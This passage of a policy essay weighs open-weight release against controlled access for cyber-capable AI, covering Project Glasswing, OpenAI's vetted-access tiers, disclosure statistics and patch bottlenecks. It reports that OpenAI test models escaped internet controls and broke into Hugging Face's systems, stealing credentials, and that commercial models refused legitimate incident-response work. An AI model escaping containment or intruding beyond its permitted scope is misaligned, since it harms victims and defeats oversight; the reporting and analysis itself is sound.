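The threshold is easiest to see with two quantities. Let *L* be the harm that control would prevent if sophisticated attackers never found a substitute. Let *G* be the net effect of broad release on everything else: the gains to defenders and other users, minus opportunistic misuse and any losses that nobody can reverse once the weights are public. If attackers do find substitutes, control prevents only the harm they would have done while waiting, which is L × ρ/(λ_S + ρ). Release is better when *G* exceeds this amount. For a positive *G*, that means:

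λ_S > ρ × (L/G − 1)

Suppose *L* is 10, *G* is 4 and the discount rate is 0.35. The threshold is then 0.35 × 1.5, or about 0.53 a year. Release is better than control if sophisticated attackers would find a substitute in less than about 1.9 years on average.

The threshold doesn't always exist. If *G* is negative, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses outweigh the benefits, control is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If *G* is 12 in this example, release is better even if they never find one. Fast substitution can reduce the harm that control prevents to zero, but it can't by itself make release beneficial. Someone who argues for release because a foreign state already has an equivalent model still has to show that *G* is positive.

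Commey considers such a state. Restriction no longer affects what the state can do, so release is worthwhile if the yearly gains to defenders and other users, minus new misuse, outweigh the one-time loss from making the weights public. With a one-time loss of 0.38 and a discount rate of 0.35, the net gain has to exceed about 0.13 a year.

The threshold also depends on how much defenders can help one another. If people with access share patches and tools, each new defender adds more than their own protection, so *G* rises and the threshold falls. This happens only if release reaches more working defenders than control would, which it easily does in the example. But Commey warns that more users add protection only if they deploy it.

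### How often each policy wins

For the full comparison, Commey assumed that harm accelerates as attackers gain on defenders and gave each policy a score, where higher is better. With the example values, the defender-first window scored highest, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. The window's best length was 1.72 years, but this is close to the two-year maximum Commey had set, so it shouldn't be read as a recommendation.

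Commey then varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations and recorded which policy scored best in each, first using the main input ranges and then wider ones.

| Policy | Score with example values | Share of wins, main ranges | Share of wins, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
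| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Each share is how often a policy won across the ranges Commey chose, not the probability that the policy is right. Changing those ranges changes the shares a great deal. With narrower ranges than the main ones, controlled access won 7.7 percent of the time and minimally restricted weights 0.5 percent. Safeguarded open weights won most often in all three designs, but with wide ranges they led controlled access by about one percentage point.

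The model is built around the question of whom restriction delays, but whether controlled access wins often depends on other assumptions. Controlled access won 25.3 percent of the combinations in which attackers were slowest to find substitutes relative to defenders, and 12.9 percent of those in which they were fastest. The level of opportunistic misuse had a much larger effect. Controlled access won 2.5 percent of combinations when misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2 percent when it was in the highest. The assumed benefits of wider access, such as lower costs and local control of data, also mattered more than the speed of substitution.

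The defender-first window won 642 combinations, but 118 of those wins were by less than 0.01, compared with a typical margin of 0.23 across all policies. Some of these narrow wins involve a window of only a few days, which is almost the same as immediate release.

In a separate test, Commey let both sides download the weights on the same day but take different amounts of time to put them to use. With the other example values unchanged, immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only when defenders put the weights to use faster than sophisticated attackers did.

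### Assumptions behind the results

The model treats the two sides' waits as independent, but one event can end both. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, and attackers and defenders could download them on the same day. If most substitutes arrived this way, either side's access advantage would be smaller than the model implies. Some advantage would remain, since Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, which a state agency is more likely to have than a small utility.

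Constant rates are also a simplification, because they imply that a substitute that hasn't arrived yet is equally likely to arrive in the next month however long attackers have already waited. If sophisticated attackers instead always got one after exactly six months, chosen defenders with μ = 2.5 would deploy first 71 percent of the time instead of 55 percent. The average wait is the same in both cases, but with a fixed wait attackers can't get a substitute in the first few weeks.

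In the model, a group has either an adequate substitute or none, but real substitutes are often good enough for some tasks and not others. An open-weight model might find simple flaws as well as a frontier model does but fail at building a complicated exploit. Attackers would then have a lower λ_S for building complicated exploits than for finding simple flaws.

The four policies also leave out Saxe's proposal of wide but monitored access to closed models. Commey's controlled access reaches few defenders, at 0.18 on a scale where open release reaches 1. Open weights therefore do better in the results partly because they are compared with a narrow form of control. Wide monitored access might give defenders much of the same benefit with less irreversible loss, but it would allow more misuse through the service.

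A deeper objection is to Commey's counting models released by other laboratories as substitutes. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than justify publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. If each laboratory uses the others' releases to justify its own, together they create the fast substitution they cite. This is a good argument against using a fixed λ_S to set policy for a whole country or industry. It is weaker for a single laboratory facing a foreign competitor it can't influence, because the competitor's model will be available whatever the laboratory decides.

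Above all, nobody has measured the rates. Commey lists six missing quantities:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to obtain an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long different kinds of defenders need, at what cost, and whether they can use it legally;
- how long it takes to get from access to working protection;
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
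- how much extra protection comes from having more defenders take part, and how the cost of turning the capability into attacks compares with the cost of turning it into protection;
- how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, as they did for Hugging Face, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own machines.

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, but this lag is only a rough guide to λ_S. A six-month lag would give a λ_S of about 2, twice the example value. However, the lag is measured between release dates, and attackers still need hardware and staff to use what they download, while those who steal or copy a closed model may not have to wait for an open one. Defenders can download the open-weight model too, so the same lag would also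 raise λ_D. To separate the two rates, Commey proposes recording four dates for every model: when it was announced, when it became available as a service, when its weights were published, and when each kind of user could actually run it.

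## Giving chosen defenders the stronger model first

A developer can create an access gap on purpose. Differential access means shaping who gets an AI capability, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted versions of this policy in 2026. Anthropic's version, Project Glasswing, left enough public records for Mosk to study what the chosen firms did with their head start.

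### Promote, manage or deny

How widely a developer should open access depends on how much damage the capability could do. Advocates of differential access distinguish three levels:

- **Promote access** suits low-risk capabilities, especially those that open-weight models already match. The developer spreads them as widely as possible, with subsidies or even open weights, because attackers gain little that they don't already have.
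- **Manage access** suits riskier capabilities. The developer checks who its customers are and turns on particular abilities for particular users. This takes a lot of administration, and some defenders won't go through the process.
- **Deny by default** suits the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give an ordinary criminal the skills of a state's hacking team. Only a few users get in, after strict vetting. Others can still benefit indirectly if the operator runs test attacks for them or builds a weaker tool for wider use.

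Ordinary safeguards are designed to prevent misuse. Under differential access, the developer also has to consider what defenders lose when it denies them access, and which defenders it should actively help.

A developer choosing which defenders get the stronger model first wants users whom many people depend on and who can keep a dangerous tool secure, but these criteria can conflict. Microsoft meets both. A small water utility meets the first but may have no security staff, and an intruder in its network could take over its access to the model. As models become more dangerous, the suitable users are increasingly limited to companies that were already well defended.

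### Project Glasswing and the size of the lead

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026, is close to the deny-by-default end of the range. It gave twelve launch partners access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. The partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and said it would not make the model generally available.

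More than 40 other organizations got access at the launch. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and about 150 more organizations followed on June 2. Anthropic did not name the 40 or the 150, which makes the program harder to study. Anthropic's terms already excluded companies controlled from China or Russia, and independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' software also got no access.

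Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, but given a program and a short instruction, the model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests the guesses and returns a report with a working exploit. The UK AI Security Institute found that it solved 73 percent of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, though nobody was defending the network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

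CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, compared models on ExploitBench, which measures the share of attack goals a model achieves when it tries to build working exploits.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, to chosen organizations | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 23, general | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, general | 38.1 |
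| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | June 16, general | 21.4 |

Mosk describes the lead as wide. It was wide over the Chinese models, but its size over GPT-5.5, which came out 16 days after Glasswing began, depends on the test. Mythos Preview scored 40 percent higher on ExploitBench, but it finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. In May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) described the two models as nearly level in recent security testing. In July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which it reports finished the same attack in 7 of 10 attempts. By that measure, for about three months Glasswing members had a more capable model than other American companies could buy.

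The models on general sale also refused much of the work that Glasswing members could do. As the raw ability of these models caught up, refusals made up more of the remaining gap.

### OpenAI's checks on who is asking

OpenAI gave more people access, but at different levels. In April 2026 it planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

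OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed in May, using a request for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw. GPT-5.5 refused under its default settings. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server, but would not run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, ran it against a live address and broke into the test service. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

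By August there were two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for research that involves attacking systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
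| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, Blue was hardly better than no special access. Its benefit was removing filters that can block more routine tasks, such as analyzing malware or checking a patch. A defender who wanted to test a system by attacking it needed Red.

Both tiers required identity checks and a legal statement that the work was authorized. OpenAI monitored use, and from September individual users had to log in with a physical security key. Such conditions can deter defenders. In the fall OpenAI told some Blue users that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models even if they had opted out. Users complained because they feared they would be training their own competitor. OpenAI then said that they could still opt out of training and that it would use the data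 only to prevent misuse, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026).

In September, OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), such a model, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without human direction. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and kept a more capable version for vetted users. GPT-6 Cyber, announced on November 5, outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

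Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI would give GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved Red customers first, and to all other Red customers in the following weeks. Researchers used the model to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many Linux exploits as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to CyberScoop, the owners had patched all of these flaws by the announcement. OpenAI also used a simulation of the July break-in at Hugging Face to train the model to stay within the systems its user is allowed to test.

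Google has a similar program, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions.

### More disclosures from the chosen firms

Mosk collected 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. Nearly all came from the CVE List, an international register that gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, and 720 came only from China's national database. The main comparison is between 13 Glasswing firms (the 12 launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms that could not use any of Anthropic's models. It covers the six months before and after the launch.

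Glasswing firms are much larger than most of the Chinese ones, so Mosk compared growth rates. For each firm *i* and month *t*, with *N* vulnerabilities disclosed:

log(1 + N) = α_i + δ_t + β × (1 if firm *i* has Glasswing access in month *t*, otherwise 0) + error

Here α_i is the firm's usual level, δ_t is whatever changed for all firms that month, and β is the extra growth that came with access. Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, the Glasswing firms disclosed roughly 120 percent more vulnerabilities than if their disclosures had grown like the Chinese firms'. A Glasswing firm disclosed an average of 29 vulnerabilities a month before the launch, so the increase is about 36 a month.

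Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times. The increase was about as large for flaws that require understanding what the software is supposed to do, such as a missing permission check, as for flaws that an automatic test can confirm.

Most of the additional flaws were probably new discoveries rather than old reports the firms had held back. Mosk checked this using the time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw. The median fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change relative to Chinese firms.

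More discoveries could have overwhelmed the people who write patches. Mosk tested for this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and records when it told the vendor and when the vendor released a fix. Glasswing firms did not become slower at releasing fixes relative to other vendors, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. The groups that package Linux for users also did not slow down, taking a median of one day to ship a fix for a Glasswing firm's flaw.

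These figures cover only flaws that firms had disclosed, and Anthropic says its partners had found many more. "No slower" is also a modest standard, because before the launch, Glasswing firms fixed only 28 percent of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days.

### How much of the increase came from Mythos Preview?

Anthropic chose large American firms whose software much of the world depends on, and those firms might have found more flaws in 2026 without its help. Several of Mosk's tests count against the simplest version of this objection. The two groups showed no clear difference in trend before March, when launch partners were already using the model. Mosk found no effect for a pretend launch one year earlier, and leaving out any one Glasswing firm made little difference. But these tests can't rule out that something else helped large American firms, but not Chinese ones, in spring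 2026.

Other AI models are the obvious alternative explanation for the increase. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public in February 2026, and Chinese firms could not use that either. When Mosk allowed for a separate change among Glasswing firms from February, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell from about 120 percent to about 63 percent. The lower figure may be too low, because the February change also includes the effect of the launch partners' early use of Mythos Preview in March. When another version of the test gave the largest firms more weight, nearly all of the increase was still linked to Mythos Preview.

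The launch partners also had other model suppliers. In May, Cisco publicly praised GPT-5.5 as an OpenAI partner, so some of Cisco's later findings may have come from OpenAI's models.

The average Glasswing firm's own staff found about 4 of its disclosed vulnerabilities a month before getting access to Mythos Preview and 32 after, which is the most direct evidence that the model helped. But reports from outsiders tripled, from 18 to 54 a month, and the firms' own finds explain only about a third of the total rise. Some outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing members, but this is less likely for individuals with no listed employer, whose reports also tripled. Many of them were probably using better public models.

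The comparison with Chinese firms also has problems. Five companies, including the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the Chinese firms' vulnerabilities, and they are not much like Microsoft or Apple. China also regulates vulnerability disclosure more tightly, although Mosk found no sign that it changed its practice around the launch.

Mosk therefore also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. These firms are a closer match, but some may have joined Glasswing in the June expansion, so the comparison stops in May. It gives an increase of about 40 percent, which is only marginally significant by Mosk's standard test. The shorter period probably explains much of the difference from 120 percent, since the increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in April and May than later. Some of the 26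 firms also had good AI. Intel and SentinelOne, for example, were among OpenAI's partners for GPT-5.5 in May.

Together, these results are good evidence that early access led firms to find and disclose more flaws. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the "more than doubled" estimate depends on the Chinese comparison and on the months after June, when many other things were changing.

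### Researchers who moved elsewhere

Vendors often pay outside researchers for each valid flaw they report. Once a vendor's staff can search the same code with a stronger model, outsiders are less likely to find a flaw first. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one vulnerability in 2024 and measured what share of each researcher's work that year was in Glasswing firms' code.

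After the launch, researchers who had worked only on that code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it than expected, judging by researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China, and they were no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether. Skilled people therefore had more time for the software of firms without access, so some of the benefit of Glasswing may have reached those firms.

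The effect is small for each person, about one fewer report every two years among the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code. Part of the decline may have started before the launch. Glasswing firms did not run short of outside help, since newcomers more than made up for those who left.

### Did attackers lose anything?

Repairing more flaws makes people safer only if attackers would otherwise have used them. Mosk used catalogs kept by CISA and the security firm VulnCheck to check how many of the disclosed vulnerabilities attackers exploited. The table gives the estimated change for Glasswing firms in percentage points, with their rate before the launch in parentheses. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

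| Share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month of disclosure | −0.92* (from 1.42%) | −0.61 (from 1.64%) |
| Within three months of disclosure | −0.78 (from 1.73%) | −1.24* (from 1.89%) |
| By the day of disclosure (zero-days) | −0.85* (from 1.20%) | −0.87* (from 1.42%) |

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, and a flaw was about 70 percent less likely to be a zero-day. These drops could mean that attackers exploited fewer flaws, which would be a large gain for defenders, or that firms disclosed more flaws that attackers were never using.

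The *number* of exploited vulnerabilities did not change significantly. Both before and after the launch, Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk's counts for each firm add up to about 343 disclosed vulnerabilities a month before the launch and about 675 a month in April and May. If 6.5 of them were exploited in each period, the exploited share falls from 1.9 percent to about 1.0 percent, a drop of 0.9 percentage points. The estimated drop relative to the 26 large firms was 1.24 points, so the increase in disclosures alone can account for roughly three quarters of it. The rest is well within the margin of error.

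Mosk reaches the same view and calls the fall "dilution". The zero-day figure is especially prone to it. Vendors learn of many zero-days because somebody detects an attack, while a flaw that an AI finds by reading code has usually not been used in one. Adding hundreds of AI-found flaws to the list lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically, even if attackers behave as before.

Attacks may still have fallen without the data clearly showing it. Relative to the 26 large firms, the number of flaws exploited within three months fell by an estimated third or so, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 68 percent fewer to 38 percent more. Before the launch, attackers had also already developed most of the zero-days they used in these months. If Glasswing firms are removing flaws that attackers would have found later, the number of zero-days should start to fall, but with only about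 four a month among these firms, the decline will take a while to detect.

The comparison with Chinese products is weaker for exploitation than for disclosures. The first public evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw typically appears 175 days after its disclosure for Chinese products, but on the same day for Glasswing firms' products. Mosk therefore had only eight exploited Chinese vulnerabilities to compare with 59 from Glasswing firms in the three-month window.

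The steady number does help with a different worry, that publishing so many flaws would give attackers a list of new targets. The additional flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones under a standard system for scoring how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Yet there was no sign that attackers used the additional flaws, which fits the earlier finding that attackers already have more vulnerabilities than they can exploit.

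### Which defenders gained

Large software makers that already had security teams clearly gained from the access gap. They found and disclosed more serious flaws, with no measurable slowdown in repair or rise in attacks. Nobody has yet shown that attacks on their products fell.

Even among the chosen firms, the gains were uneven. Microsoft and Google accounted for about 70 percent of the increase in monthly disclosures from before the launch to the June to September period. The Linux Foundation's disclosures rose from about 9 a month to 13 in April and May, then fell back to between 9 and 10. JPMorganChase disclosed none. It may have used the model to secure its own systems, but a study of published vulnerabilities wouldn't show that.

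Oracle, which was not a launch partner, had the largest increase, from 28 disclosures per month before the launch to 719 per month from June to September. Anthropic hasn't said whether Oracle joined in the June expansion. If it did, its figures suggest that wider access can bring large gains quickly, at least to a company of that size. Otherwise, they suggest that a company could make such gains without Mythos Preview.

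Smaller organizations mostly have to benefit from stronger models through other organizations. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that in June OpenAI began letting approved security companies use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in products for their customers. A school that would never apply for vetted access could get some of the benefit through those products. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical support for defenders of essential services. The training and support may matter as much as the discount, since many of these organizations have few people to act on what a model finds.

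Users of Microsoft's or Google's software, including those in China, can also benefit without access to the model because the patches go to everyone, but only if they install them. Mosk's data stop when a vendor or Linux distributor releases a fix, so they can't show whether a hospital running Windows was any harder to break into by September.

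## From access to a repaired system

A stronger model makes a hospital safer only if several steps succeed. Someone has to qualify for access, and the model has to answer the request instead of refusing it. Then someone has to check that the reported flaw is real and write a patch, and the hospital has to install the patch.

These steps happen one after another, so speeding up one may shorten the total very little. Suppose finding a flaw takes 30 days, checking it takes 5, patching it takes 20 and installing the patch takes 45. If AI cuts the first step to one day, the process still takes 71 days instead of 100. Mosk measured no slowdown in large vendors' repairs despite the extra flaws that AI found in 2026, but those vendors have security teams and many other defenders don't.

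### Getting access and getting an answer

Qualifying for access became easier during 2026. In October, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic had merged Project Glasswing with a separate verification program and now offered three levels of access. People who maintain open-source software can also benefit without using the model themselves. Since October 8, they have been able to sign up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which searches their code and sends them the results, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German trade article. The team behind curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, applied in late October and heard back on November 5.

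A hospital didn't write most of the software it runs, so a model that finds flaws in source code is of limited use to it. But the hospital may need AI urgently when someone breaks into its systems, and a model's refusal to help at that point could do serious harm.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI later reported that the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected login credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected them, but its staff did not yet know whose AI it was.

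The staff needed to work out from a record of more than 17,000 events what the agents had done, which credentials they had touched and which actions were decoys. The staff first gave the record to commercial frontier models. Fortune (2026), drawing on a later Hugging Face report, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The record was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one.

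Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. By its account, AI did in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran on its own machines, the credentials in the record never left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

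This case shows that safeguards can block a legitimate responder during a real attack, and that an open-weight model can be good enough to reconstruct the attack. It doesn't show how common such refusals are or how much harm they do. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether an unrestricted frontier model would have been faster or caught things that GLM-5.2 missed. The refusals may have done little harm, since the staff had already detected the intrusion and still finished quickly. They were probably not a fluke, because most of the closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested also refused many safe requests, though those were test questions rather than emergencies.

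Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, because its business is hosting open-weight models and it has staff who know how to run them. A hospital in the same position might have had no second model to try. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether preparing a model was worthwhile for an organization without a powerful server.

The substitute also has to suit the task. Commey notes that a model good enough to find vulnerabilities may not be good enough to reconstruct an attack or install patches. The reverse can also be true, so GLM-5.2's success with the attack record is little evidence of how well it would find or repair flaws.

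### Counting findings and fixes

Once a model does answer, someone has to check its findings. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that follows the flaws its models find in open-source software through this process. It doesn't cover what Glasswing members find in their own products. These were the totals on November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before anyone has checked them | 37,966 |
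| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability. Anthropic pays six firms to reproduce candidates, judge how serious they are and write reports on the real ones. It says that this human review is the step that limits the pace, and that it and the firms have confirmed many flaws they have not had the capacity to report.

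The firms reviewed only about 17 percent of the candidates and confirmed 94.2 percent of those. That rate is good evidence that the models seldom report bugs that don't exist, at least among the reviewed candidates. It is much weaker evidence of how many findings are worth a maintainer's time, because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

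The security company VulnCheck judged the same program a failure. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixes for the 37,966 findings, and only 15 new fixes since early September. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as KIberblick points out, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in looking successful, so the source of the numbers matters.

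Garrity counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a coded fingerprint, which commits Anthropic to the details without revealing them, and Anthropic adds information as the flaw moves toward publication. The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report.

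Delay probably explains part of the gap but can't explain all of it. Anthropic normally waits 45 days after a patch before it publishes a flaw's details, as VulnCheck described in June, and it updates the ledger only occasionally. But Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in early September, while the ledger showed 202. Eight weeks later the ledger showed only 217. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, so "15 fixes in two months" is almost certainly a large undercount.

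VulnCheck also misread the roughly 1,650 findings that the ledger marks as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, but Garrity took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. The duplicates are still a burden for maintainers, because Anthropic had already reported many of them. Garrity's worry has some support elsewhere in the data, since maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

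The dashboard's own figures still show slow repair. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities by May 22, of which 97 had patches. Even if all 629 patches released by November were for that first group, about 60 percent of the group would still have had no patch after more than five months. The true share is probably higher, because some of the patches must have been for later reports, although duplicates among the early reports could lower it.

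The backlog is growing as well. Between late May and early November, the number of candidates rose by about 15,000, reports to maintainers by about 3,500 and patches by 532. Many of the 37,966 candidates will turn out to be duplicates or harmless, so the total overstates the number of open flaws. But Anthropic itself said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now limited progress more than finding them did.

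### The work that reached curl

curl gives a closer view of what maintainers do with these reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), so a serious flaw in it could affect a large part of the internet.

The first results from OSS Scanner contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* how the team spent days assessing them:

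| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The model found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, but only five were security problems, all minor. The one report that was completely wrong had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. About 80 percent of the reports were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43 percent of the other vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. Part of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability.

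An outside security firm's check doesn't settle these questions, because they depend on how people use the program. Stenberg describes the problems in this batch as more theoretical than the ones users report, and some as unlikely to cause trouble in practice. Stenberg says many other recent reports to curl rely on strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Claude also tends to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Garrity found that, among findings in the ledger that both had rated by September, Claude had rated 91.5 percent as critical or high, while the maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way.

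Many of the 45 reports included suggested patches. Some patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs still had no fix when Stenberg published the results. His team had asked for the scan to improve curl, but he thinks they may reconsider if the findings stay this trivial.

Another Anthropic finding was far more valuable. Anthropic's Luna Tong used OSS Scanner to find what Stenberg calls one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. If someone uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could in principle take control of their computer. The team rated the flaw high instead of critical because a successful attack would require many conditions at once and a crash was much more likely. One finding like this may justify a lot of time spent on minor ones, but maintainers can't know which report contains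 it until they have read them.

Better AI has made this harder in one respect. Until early 2026, AI users sent curl many reports of flaws that didn't exist, which its maintainers could reject. Those reports have nearly stopped, and Stenberg describes the problem now as "high volume, high quality", with hundreds of reports in a few months, all written with some help from AI. Dropping out of OSS Scanner wouldn't solve it, because other people with good models would probably find and report the same flaws.

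Since October 26, curl has therefore handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Only high and critical ones stay private until there is a patch. Stenberg says the key maintainers were close to the limit of what they could manage, and that the new policy shares out the work but doesn't reduce it.

### How attackers use a published patch

A patch protects the people who install it, but it also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the program's code before and after the change. If the new version rejects file names longer than 255 characters, for example, the old one probably mishandled them. An attacker can then write an input that triggers the flaw, develop it into an exploit and search the internet for machines that still run the old version. AI can help with each of these tasks.

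Attackers may start even earlier with open-source software, since developers often make their changes in public before they release a new version. Under curl's new policy, a minor flaw becomes public as soon as someone reports it, though the release that fixes it may be weeks away. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time, so he keeps serious flaws private. He has also noticed that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" feeds them to models to look for similar mistakes nearby. These researchers report what they find, but an attacker could run the same search without reporting the results.

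Anthropic waits 45 days before explaining a flaw, but it can't hide the patch during that time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company plans to shorten its disclosure period for high and critical flaws from the usual 90 days to 30 in January 2027. A shorter deadline gives attackers less time to find the same flaw before users hear of it. For a project as overloaded as curl, it also raises the chance that the details come out before a patch exists.

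Withholding the patch itself would usually be worse, because every user would stay exposed to anyone who found the flaw independently. Publishing it moves the danger from all users to those who install it late. Attackers were exploiting the ActiveMQ flaw within weeks of the patch, when thousands of servers were still unpatched.

So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic's models have found. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the low number is equally consistent with owners repairing the flaws before attackers could exploit them. The figure is also early, since many of these flaws became public only recently.

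### Organizations that install patches late

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls the slowest defenders "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. The paper cites a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

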